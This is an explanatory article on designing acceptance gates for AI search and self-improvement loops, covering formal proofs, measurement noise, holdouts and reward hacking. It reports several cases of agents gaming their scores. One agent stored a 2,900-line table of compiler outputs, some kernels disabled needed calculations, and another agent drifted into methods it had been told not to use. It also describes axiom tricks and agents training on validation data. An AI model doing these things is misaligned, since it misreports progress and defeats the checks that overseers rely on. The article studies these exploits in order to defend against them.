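A proof checker can verify that a program matches a written description of its behavior, for inputs of any size and without a reference program. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The proposer has to supply a proof along with its program. In systems such as Lean and Rocq, a relatively small program called the kernel then checks the proof step by step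 and accepts or rejects it.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The same argument applies to STOKE's random proposals, but a language model makes much better proposals.

Until recently, the obstacle was the effort of writing the proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Language models have since reduced that effort. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

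The method turns existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds generated data to a library. Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

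All the project's libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for testing open-source software with random inputs (fuzzing). While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof covers the corrected version, not the one people were already using.

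Proofs of this size are awkward to use as a gate for every proposal, even when a model writes them. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A loop that edits the program has to repair the proof after each change, and a correct change fails the gate if the model cannot find a new proof. Claude also could not prove some targets at all. For most loops, it makes sense to filter proposals with tests and ask for proofs only of the few that look worth keeping.

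Checking a finished proof takes much less work than finding it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read in full. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independently written kernel checked the complete proof in under 28 minutes.

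The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four criteria it applied, which would also suit a harness that accepts proofs from an agent:

1. The statement is right. Experts in number theory and in Lean had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reproduced the same exported proof.
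3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. The community put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Each of these precautions guards against something an agent could exploit. For example, Lean lets a file declare new axioms, so an agent could declare the conclusion as an axiom and the code would compile. Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers also ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with them.

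Using several kernels matters because a kernel can have bugs. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on interpreting claims about AI-written proofs. If the checkers are independent, a false proof would have to exploit a different flaw in each one to pass. According to the Lean community blog, a formal proof based on set theory rules out any such flaw in two of the checkers.

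### When the specification is wrong or incomplete

A proof shows that a program meets its written specification. If the specification for the sorting function required only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and the kernel would correctly accept its proof. Improving the kernel would not catch this, because the flaw is in the specification.

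The no-crash theorems have a similar gap because, as EconoTimes points out, they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A search loop that used such a theorem as its only gate would allow the kind of deletion that GenProg accepted. A library that ignored its input and returned immediately would never crash, so it would pass unless the fuzz test also checked the results.

A specification also includes a model of the machine, and the proof applies only to behavior within that model. The 239 programs run on a modeled RISC-V processor, with one thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. For another type of processor, the compiler would produce different machine code, which the proofs do not cover. No such model includes physical effects, such as a signal that arrives too late on a real chip.

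Equivalence checks need specifications too, because someone has to define which results must be equal. STOKE compares only the outputs listed as used by the rest of the program. If the list omits an output that the program uses, a rewrite that corrupts that output passes, and the search will favor such a rewrite whenever it saves an instruction. Specifications also commonly omit running time. A faster encryption routine might give the same answers as the original but take longer for some secret keys than for others, which can reveal the keys to an attacker.

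Lean code attached to a mathematics paper may not prove the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, and Xena reports that around 45 percent came with some Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the same post counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, so this was not a deception, though readers could easily misunderstand what had been proved. A harness that checked only whether the code compiled would still have counted all 38 as proved.

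People can check a specification more easily than a program, because it is usually much shorter than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. An agent writes the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepts a proof only if the kernel checks it against the approved specifications. There is about one line to trust for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to review.

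In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalize a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real, but say that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is sound, because a model can make the same mistake about a program's purpose in both the code and the specification, and the proof will then succeed.

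Some important rules may not be written down, such as the implicit ones that logic bugs violate. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model's unconfirmed bug report is too unreliable to serve as a gate, but a confirmed bug can become a new test or a new line in the specification.

In a search loop, the specification belongs in a file the agent cannot edit, since weakening a theorem is often easier than proving it. Builders can also test the specification with programs they know to be wrong. For example, if they can prove that a version of the sorting function that always returns an empty list meets the specification, the specification is missing a rule.

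## Building the performance gate: noise, repeated testing and reused benchmarks

A proposal that computes the right answers still has to score better than the incumbent. Most scores vary slightly between measurements. Training runs start from random numbers, timers pick up other activity on the machine, and a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that matter. The performance gate has to separate real gains from lucky measurements hundreds of times in a long search, usually on the same data.

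### Why "keep it if it scores higher" fails

Suppose a loop tries 100 proposals that each perform exactly as well as the original program, and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s. Any one proposal is as likely to look worse as better, but the highest-scoring one looks about 2.5s better than it is, on average. With 1,000 proposals, this average rises to about 3.2s, and even with four it is 1.03s. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because choosing the highest of several noisy scores also selects for luck.

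A loop such as autoresearch, which tries one proposal at a time, accumulates this luck in steps. It keeps a worthless proposal whenever one sets a new record. If the loop measured the original program once, the expected number of such records in n tries is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

This comes to about 4 in 100 tries and 6 in 700, whatever the noise level. Karpathy's longer run kept 20 of 700 changes, so luck alone is unlikely to explain them all. More than 6 could still be false, because each real improvement gives the loop a newly measured incumbent and restarts the count.

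The luck also stays in the incumbent's recorded score. After 100 worthless proposals, that score is about 2.5s above the program's true level. A later proposal that is truly better by 1s then has only a 7 percent chance of beating the recorded score. If the harness measured the incumbent again for each comparison, the chance would be 76 percent. Early false acceptances can therefore make real improvements less likely to be accepted for the rest of the search.

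Measuring the incumbent again carries a different risk. Suppose every proposal makes the program worse by 0.5s. With one new measurement of each version, 36 percent of the proposals would look better than the incumbent, and the loop would accept them. The program would get worse by an average of 0.18s per proposal, while the log would record each accepted change as a gain.

### How far reported gains exceed real ones

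*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured these effects in loops where Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a fixed selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. They wrote down the design and hypotheses of their main study before the first run, and repeated each condition eight times.

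The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On a task of sorting customers' messages to a bank, the average reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

A larger selection set sometimes also led to better instructions. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 types, the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points when the selection set grew from 16 to 256 questions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, no condition gained more than 3.1 points, and the larger selection set made no clear difference.

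The size of the winner's curse in a single round depends on how much the proposals really differ. In a simplified form of Hu and Tang's model, the best-scoring proposal overstates its gain on average by

κ × s² ÷ √(d² + s²)

Here d is the standard deviation of the proposals' true effects, and κ depends on the number of proposals (1.03 for four). If the proposals are all equally good, d is zero and the formula gives κs, as in the opening example. Suppose d is 5 points and s is 5.6 points with 16 questions. Because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, it falls to 1.4 points with 256. The measured gain of the highest-scoring of four proposals then exceeds its true gain by an average of 4.3 points with 16 questions and 0.4 points with 256.

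Accepting proposals based on measured gain makes this worse when most proposals are harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of the new instructions improved on the current ones. If a proposal is actually 1s worse but still passes, its measured gain overstates the true change by about 1.5s on average.

There is weaker evidence that lucky incumbents block later gains. With 16 questions, changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, whereas the model predicts 9.7 points for fresh data. This fits the idea that an incumbent with an inflated score is harder to beat. However, drawing a new selection set every round did not increase the final gain in the one setting where the researchers tried it, and that test had only three runs.

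Existing tools for optimizing prompts have the same problem. GEPA, which revises a program's instructions in response to its mistakes, reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC with 16 validation questions, when the real gain was 19.2. On the banking task, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. A larger validation set did not improve GEPA's results, because it allowed far less search for the same number of evaluations. In the longer runs, GEPA collected 91 programs with 16 questions and only 9 with 256. A small validation set can therefore be enough to find a better program even when it is too small to measure the improvement.

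### Measuring the noise first

A builder needs to know s before choosing a threshold. They can measure it directly by running the unchanged incumbent through the complete harness several times and seeing how much its score varies.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for studies of self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers. It evaluated Qwen3-8B twice without training it in between. Based on one answer to each of 200 math problems, the unchanged model appeared to have learned to solve 6 problems and forgotten how to solve 9. Most of these changes came from the server processing requests in batches. In a direct comparison, sending requests one at a time reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8 to 2 percent.

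Taking more answers per problem does not solve this if the statistic is too sensitive to chance. One common measure counts problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterward. When evaluated again without any training, the model solved 7 of 25 such problems, or 28 percent. Three runs of a form of self-training scored between 17 and 36 percent, within the range that the unchanged model produced across repeated evaluations.

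Requiring two successes removed all 7 false gains but did not fully fix the problem. Over 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the rate of false gains was still 5.8 percent. A single measurement of the noise is also unreliable. Xu and colleagues found that four repeated evaluations were too few for a stable estimate of this rate, while nine were enough.

Their alternative pools 11 evaluations of the original model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and tests each problem separately with a correction for the number of problems. It found no gains in 11 checks on the unchanged model. It detected gains from training on a stronger model's answers, which improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Self-training improved results on at most two of them.

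Repeating the evaluation does not capture variation between training runs. Three runs of the same self-training method changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training runs for this reason.

Some agents measure the noise without being told to. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports on 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Their instructions included a noise estimate that was slightly too large, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the noise themselves. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the results, but this does not show that measuring the noise caused the success, because stronger models may both check the noise and have better ideas.

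In 42 runs, the agents also discovered that training the same model twice from the same random seed gave different losses, a fact the instructions deliberately left out. The losses differed because calculations on GPUs are not perfectly repeatable. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so agents could compare two recipes more precisely by running both from the same seed.

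### Pairing, thresholds and re-tests

Pairing runs by seed removes the noise that both versions share. If the seed accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in a score and affects both versions in the same way, pairing cuts the noise in a comparison by a factor of 3.2. Without pairing, the same precision would take ten times as many runs.

Benchmark questions can be paired too. Suppose the incumbent answers 1,600 of 2,000 questions correctly and a proposal answers 1,620. If the two versions had been tested on separate random sets of questions, luck would give the proposal a lead at least this large about 21 percent of the time. But if both were tested on the same questions, their results differ on only 100 of them, and the proposal is right on 60 of those, the probability of it winning that many by luck is 2.8 percent. This paired sign test ignores the 1,900 questions where the results match.

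The next step is to set a threshold based on the noise. Prime Intellect's target loss was 3.28, but a record required a mean below 3.27859 over eight seeds that the agents could not change. The company estimates that a recipe would pass by luck about one time in a thousand, which implies that s for a single run is about 0.0013. Under this rule, the starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, although the public leaderboard had accepted it at 3,250.

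A threshold of zero lets noise through even on held-out data. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an agent for answering questions about long chat histories. It accepts a repair only if accuracy on held-out questions does not fall. The check was useful, since one run gained 18 points on the questions used for repairs but only 4 on the held-out ones. But in one of five data splits, the loop accepted changes whose effects were within the noise and gained only 1 point, compared with 5 to 10 in the others. Nakajima recommends a stricter threshold and a rule for stopping when progress levels off.

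A gate can apply a strict standard without running every proposal many times if it re-tests the promising ones. Suppose the incumbent's score is accurate and a real improvement raises the score by 2s. A gate that measures each proposal once needs a threshold of 3.3s to keep the chance of accepting any of 100 worthless proposals near 5 percent, and only 10 percent of real improvements would pass.

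A two-stage gate could instead run each proposal once, discard those that score less than 1s above the incumbent, and give the rest eight new runs. If the average of the new runs has to beat the incumbent by more than 1.1s, about 84 percent of real improvements pass both stages, and the chance of any false acceptance falls below 2 percent. Around 16 of the 100 worthless proposals reach the second stage, which adds about 130 runs. The average must leave out the first score, which is probably too high because it was used to select the proposal.

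The stronger agents in Prime Intellect's experiment worked in much this way. They tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their noise estimates justified it. They also removed changes that no longer helped and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a previous project in which one round of removing components and retuning settings improved a record by about 20 steps because some components had been hurting the result.

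The comparison between models is also noisy. Two runs by the same model could end 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs. Opus 5's lead of 10 steps over Kimi K3 is therefore too small to rank them. Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to luck.

### Correcting for repeated use of one benchmark

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons a loop accepts false improvements. The loop picks the luckiest of several candidates in a round, it runs many tests over many rounds, and its later proposals adapt to earlier results on the same data. Standard corrections for the number of tests cover only the first two, because they assume that the choice of what to test did not depend on the test data.

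Sun and colleagues compared eight acceptance rules on a forest cover prediction task. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program. The researchers ran each search with 30 random seeds. Throughout a search, the rules used the same 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation examples. The researchers used a holdout of 50,000 examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The table gives the total number of false acceptances over the 30 searches and the average real gain in percentage points.

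| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per search (2,000 examples) | False acceptances (2,000) | Real gain (2,000) | False acceptances (10,000) | Real gain (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if above the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Archive, as in the agent SICA | 12.3 | 72 | 6.36 | 62 | 6.56 |
| Archive, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 | 18 | 4.03 |
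| Population of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Population divided into niches | 12.3 | 71 | 6.46 | 44 | 6.37 |
| Paired test, 5% error per test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Paired test, corrected for 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE, the researchers' method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, the simplest rule made 75 false acceptances, or 19 percent of everything it kept. The paired test with a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests made no false acceptances but lost two-thirds of the real gain. Like the method SGM, this correction divides one error allowance among all the tests, which leaves 0.003 percent for each.

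To pass a paired test, a change needs a measured gain of roughly

z × √(q ÷ n)

where n is the number of examples, q is the share on which the two versions disagree, and z depends on the allowed error. For the corrected test, z is 4.0. If q is 10 percent, a change must appear to gain 2.8 points with 2,000 examples but only 1.3 with 10,000. The simplest rule gained its 7 points in 13 steps that averaged about half a point, so the corrected test probably missed many small improvements. With 10,000 examples, it lost only about 0.3 points of the final gain.

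REUSE adds a correction for adaptive proposals. The harness tells the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any, and gives it no scores. This limits the number of feedback histories the proposer could have received after a given number of rounds. For example, ten rounds with two acceptances and eight candidates per round allow 45 × 8², or 2,880 histories. REUSE divides its error allowance among all possible histories, so there is at least a 95 percent probability that every accepted change in a search is a real improvement.

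This division alone probably does not explain why REUSE gained so much more than the corrected test with 2,000 examples. If all eight candidates go to the test, REUSE is more lenient at first but becomes stricter after the first acceptance. The method also lets the proposer choose one candidate on separate development data before each test. This removes the penalty for testing eight, which may explain more of the difference.

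REUSE's record of no false acceptances is also uncertain, because with 2,000 examples it accepted about 96 changes in total, which is statistically compatible with a false share of up to 3 percent. The simplest rule achieved the same real gain despite its 75 false acceptances, so most of those changes must have done little harm. Someone who only wants a better classifier could use either rule on this task. The stricter rule matters to someone who has to explain which changes worked, or whose false acceptances might damage something the score doesn't measure.

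The ordinary paired test did well here but poorly in Hu and Tang's loops. With 16 questions, its final gains on TREC were 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than the simple rule's. A proposal needs at least five wins and no losses to pass such a test, an apparent gain of 31 points. No acceptance rule can make up for the information that too small an evaluation set lacks, and two other rules did not beat the simple one either. One estimated each proposal's true effect from earlier pilot runs, and the other chose a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the rest.

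### Limiting what the proposer learns

An agent that sees exact scores can adapt its proposals to the quirks of the evaluation data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a harness that returns one bit per attempt, indicating only whether the new model beat the best so far. They call this a ladder mechanism, after a 2015 method by Blum and Hardt that returned rounded scores. Agents based on Claude Opus used this harness on eight datasets, for tasks including image classification and language modeling. On all eight, their held-out performance matched or slightly beat that of agents that saw full scores.

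Other results in the study suggest why one bit was enough. A fresh agent given only the training data and a 32-token description of a strategy matched the original result at 38 of 41 points in the searches. The successful strategies were mostly combinations of familiar choices, which take few words to describe. Many also differed enough in performance for "better" or "not better" to guide the search.

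One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far the validation score can stray from true performance. Suppose an agent makes at most 50 attempts. The first always counts as an improvement, so the seventh improvement depends on which 6 of the other 49 attempts also succeeded. There are about 14 million possibilities. If N is the number of possible histories, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the allowed error, the true accuracy lies within

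√(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

of the measured one. With 5,000 examples and an overall error of 5 percent divided among seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. Fourteen million histories only double the margin because the formula uses their logarithm. A sharper version gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy stayed within them.

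The agents that saw full scores did not overfit noticeably either, and their models were about as good, so the main advantage of the one-bit mechanism was its guarantee. The mechanism also needs a reasonably large dataset. With 16 questions, the margin required for even the first improvement would be 42 points. In Hu and Tang's main study, the proposers saw neither scores nor questions from the selection set, but the reported results were still 13 to 20 points too high with the smallest set.

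The guarantee depends on keeping the validation data itself away from the agent. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to that data and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 points in the searches, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples. The researchers also shrank some validation sets or added wrong labels to encourage memorization, so the experiment does not show how often access alone would lead to overfitting.

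### Saving some data until the search is over

If the loop checks a holdout before accepting each change, that holdout gradually becomes part of the selection data, so the final result needs data the loop has never used. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, builds this rule into a version of autoresearch for economists. The protocol keeps autoresearch's instructions, fixed evaluator and single editable script, and also requires a log of every attempt. After the search ends, a researcher scores the selected script once on the unused holdout.

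Shin used the protocol to look for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total on forecasts for 2000 to 2016. The data for 2017 to 2025 entered the project only after the searches ended. The table shows each method's typical forecast error divided by that of a simple average of the forecasts, so a number below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the simple average.

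| Method | Search period | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best earlier averaging method in the search period | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

All three runs beat the older methods during the search, but Run 3 did worse than the simple average on the holdout. Run 2's improvement shrank from 49 percent in the search to 19 percent on the holdout. Someone choosing between Runs 1 and 3 by search score would have picked the wrong one.

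The holdout contains only 36 quarters, and none of the improvements on it is statistically significant. Shin points out that the language model may have learned about the holdout years during training. The log shows that when progress slowed, the searches drifted toward combining the original method with others, which the agent had been instructed not to do. Someone who read only the final scores would not have known that the agent had changed the task.

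Even a small final holdout can correct the average bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, using a tenth of the loop's nominal evaluation budget. This reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

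### Comparing the search with independent sampling

A holdout can confirm that the final program is better than the original, but not that the search method was responsible. A model might find an equally good program by writing thousands from the task description alone. Comparing the loop with this baseline, called independent sampling, shows how much the loop gained by building on earlier results.

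The number of runs also affects how methods rank. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) compared three evolutionary search methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud locations at low cost, EvoX had the lowest average score per run but the highest best score across 40 runs. Papers often rank methods using one to three runs, which can put the wrong method first.

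A follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), compared the same methods with independent sampling. Each proposal in an evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, because its prompt included earlier programs. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. The usual comparison, with equal numbers of proposals, therefore gave evolution nearly six times as many tokens as sampling.

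With equal token budgets, evolution scored at most 5 percent higher than sampling on 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and slightly lower on one of those 12. It won by 23 to 28 percent on the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that problem, editing a good program kept producing improvements. Before making these comparisons, the researchers removed programs that exploited errors in the scoring, including one that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

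These results may understate the benefit of evolution in longer searches. The comparison ended when the independent samples ran out, after evolution had used about a fifth of its logged runs. Evolution's scores were still rising then, while sampling's had nearly leveled off on most tasks. Small percentage differences can also be important. In circle packing, evolution led by 1 to 4 percent. A 1 percent lead there is about 0.026, and a far smaller gain over AlphaEvolve's result would set a new record.

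## Detecting gains that exist only in the score

A lucky score usually shrinks when someone measures the same program again, but a score raised by reward hacking stays high. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving, or while harming, what the score was meant to measure. For example, if a harness always times a sorting function on the same lists, a proposal could store the sorted versions of those lists in advance. It would be as fast in the hundredth run as in the first, so repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the problem, but timing the function on new lists would.

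Reward hacking also becomes more likely as a search gets longer. If one proposal in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the harness, the chance of at least one exploit is about 10 percent after 100 proposals, 63 percent after 1,000 and more than 99.9 percent after 10,000. The winner's curse, which comes from luck, grows much more slowly and is only about 1.5 times as large with 10,000 worthless proposals as with 100. An exploit can raise the score by any amount, and once the loop keeps it, later proposals build on it.

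### How often a higher score brings no real gain

Weco, which sells AI research agents, measured gains that exist only in the score in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Agents optimized code for 100 steps while seeing only a public proxy score. The researchers then measured the real effect in a private evaluation and counted an optimization as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one.

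On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents optimized GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's individual operations. The public score measured a kernel's speed on its own, and the private score measured the speed of training a whole model that used it. On 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the public score covered a limited set of test cases and the private score covered the full set. Across three models and five versions of the agent, 73.8 percent of the optimizations on KernelBench and 46.8 percent on ALE-Bench raised the public score without a real gain.

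No model was consistently the most honest. Without any countermeasure, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0 percent) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3 percent). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5 percent) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7 percent).

On KernelBench, the problem grew from 26.4 percent at 10 steps to 57.8 percent at 100. The researchers call these figures rates of reward hacking in the abstract, but in the main text they describe them as the gap between success on the proxy and real success. The overall figure of 73.8 percent is higher than either, so it must use a somewhat different definition or set of runs. The researchers suggest that early steps capture most of the real gains and later ones increasingly exploit the proxy.

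These rates include more than cheating. Some kernels did exploit the proxy, for example by disabling the calculations that a model needs in order to learn. But a kernel can also be honestly faster and make almost no difference to training. If an operation takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, training as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 1 percent of the time speeds up training by only 0.5 percent. If the measured training speed varies by 1 percent from run to run, this real gain would show up as no gain about 31 percent of the time, and the study would count it as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, some of the apparent reward hacking may be lucky scores on a small set of test cases.

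A later study by the same team, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), includes a case that leaves no such doubt. The team asked agents to write 30 large programs, with visible tests of individual features and held-out tests that combined those features. When the task was to write a C compiler, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones, but the search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

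Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed in combination. One database, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. This is closer to unfinished work than to cheating, but the visible score is just as misleading.

Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap between visible and held-out scores from 35 to 9 points for the database, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. The researchers think that more tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the information, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

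### Having a model review the work

The workshop study also tested whether agents could catch their own reward hacking. In each review, the agent examined its code changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it was, later prompts included that warning. The table gives the share of optimizations that counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

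| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing every new best score cut reward hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but increased it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. This may be because an agent can recognize a disabled calculation by reading the code, but cannot tell from the code alone that a scheduling rule suits only the visible test cases. There is no obvious reason why about 15 random reviews in a run would help when 10 or 20 do not, so the improvement at 15 percent may come from some other difference between the runs and is too uncertain for a builder to rely on.

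In Vesper, the system that Ishibashi and colleagues used for circle packing, an independent reviewer agent inspects every program after scoring. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents of later ones. The reviewer flagged programs only from the stronger of the two models tested.

The reviews did not lead to better packings. With the stronger model, the best total was 2.636 in one setup with reviews and 2.631 in the other. Without reviews, both setups reached 2.636 once the researchers discarded scores above 3, which are impossible for this problem. With the weaker model, the searches without reviews did slightly better, possibly because reviewing used part of a fixed token budget. Each setup had only two runs, so these small differences mean little, but discarding scores above 3 appears to have worked as well as the reviewer.

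The experiment did not measure how many exploits the reviewer missed. The reviewer was also the cheaper of the two models, and verifiers tend to miss more of the mistakes that capable models make. Even with a good reviewer, a search that keeps the highest-scoring program can still select an exploit. If 50 of 500 programs exploit the scorer and the reviewer catches 90 percent of them, five remain, and any of them could have the highest score. Reviews are therefore most useful alongside limits on possible scores and a closer look at the few top-scoring programs.

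### Selecting on hidden scores

If the agent sees one score and the harness selects on another, exploiting the visible score no longer helps a proposal get accepted. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in AIDE², Weco's system for improving its own research agent. An outer agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version works on a fixed set of tasks, guided by public scores, and submits one solution per task. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if the average score of those solutions on hidden data beats the current version's. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

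Weco then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks used for selection. Noqta reports the results Weco first published in July 2026, and the September paper gives somewhat different figures.

| Agent | July figures | September figures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 63% | 55% |
| Final agent from AIDE² | 34% | 32% |
| Weco's human-designed agent | 42% | 39% |

The September figures come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so they correspond to 21, 12 and 15 cases of reward hacking. The July percentages match 24, 13 and 16 cases out of 38, so the revision may have changed the count by one to three cases per agent. The final agent had only three fewer cases than the human-designed one, which is too few to show a difference. The drop from 21 to 12 is more convincing, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time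 in 20, even if the cases were independent. They are not fully independent, because the same kernel can appear in several training programs.

It is also unclear whether hidden selection caused the drop. The paper acknowledges that its results do not identify which rewrites were responsible. Testing the effect of hidden selection would require a second search that selects on public scores, for comparison. Noqta describes three defenses that the loop built into the agent: a warning in the prompt against overfitting, checks on the output and a rule against outlying scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule on the held-out runs and found that it never changed which solution the agent chose.

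The final agent also patched a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. Weco points out that the agent repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but an agent that can fix its own scoring can also distort it, so it would be safer for the agent to report such flaws and let a person fix them.

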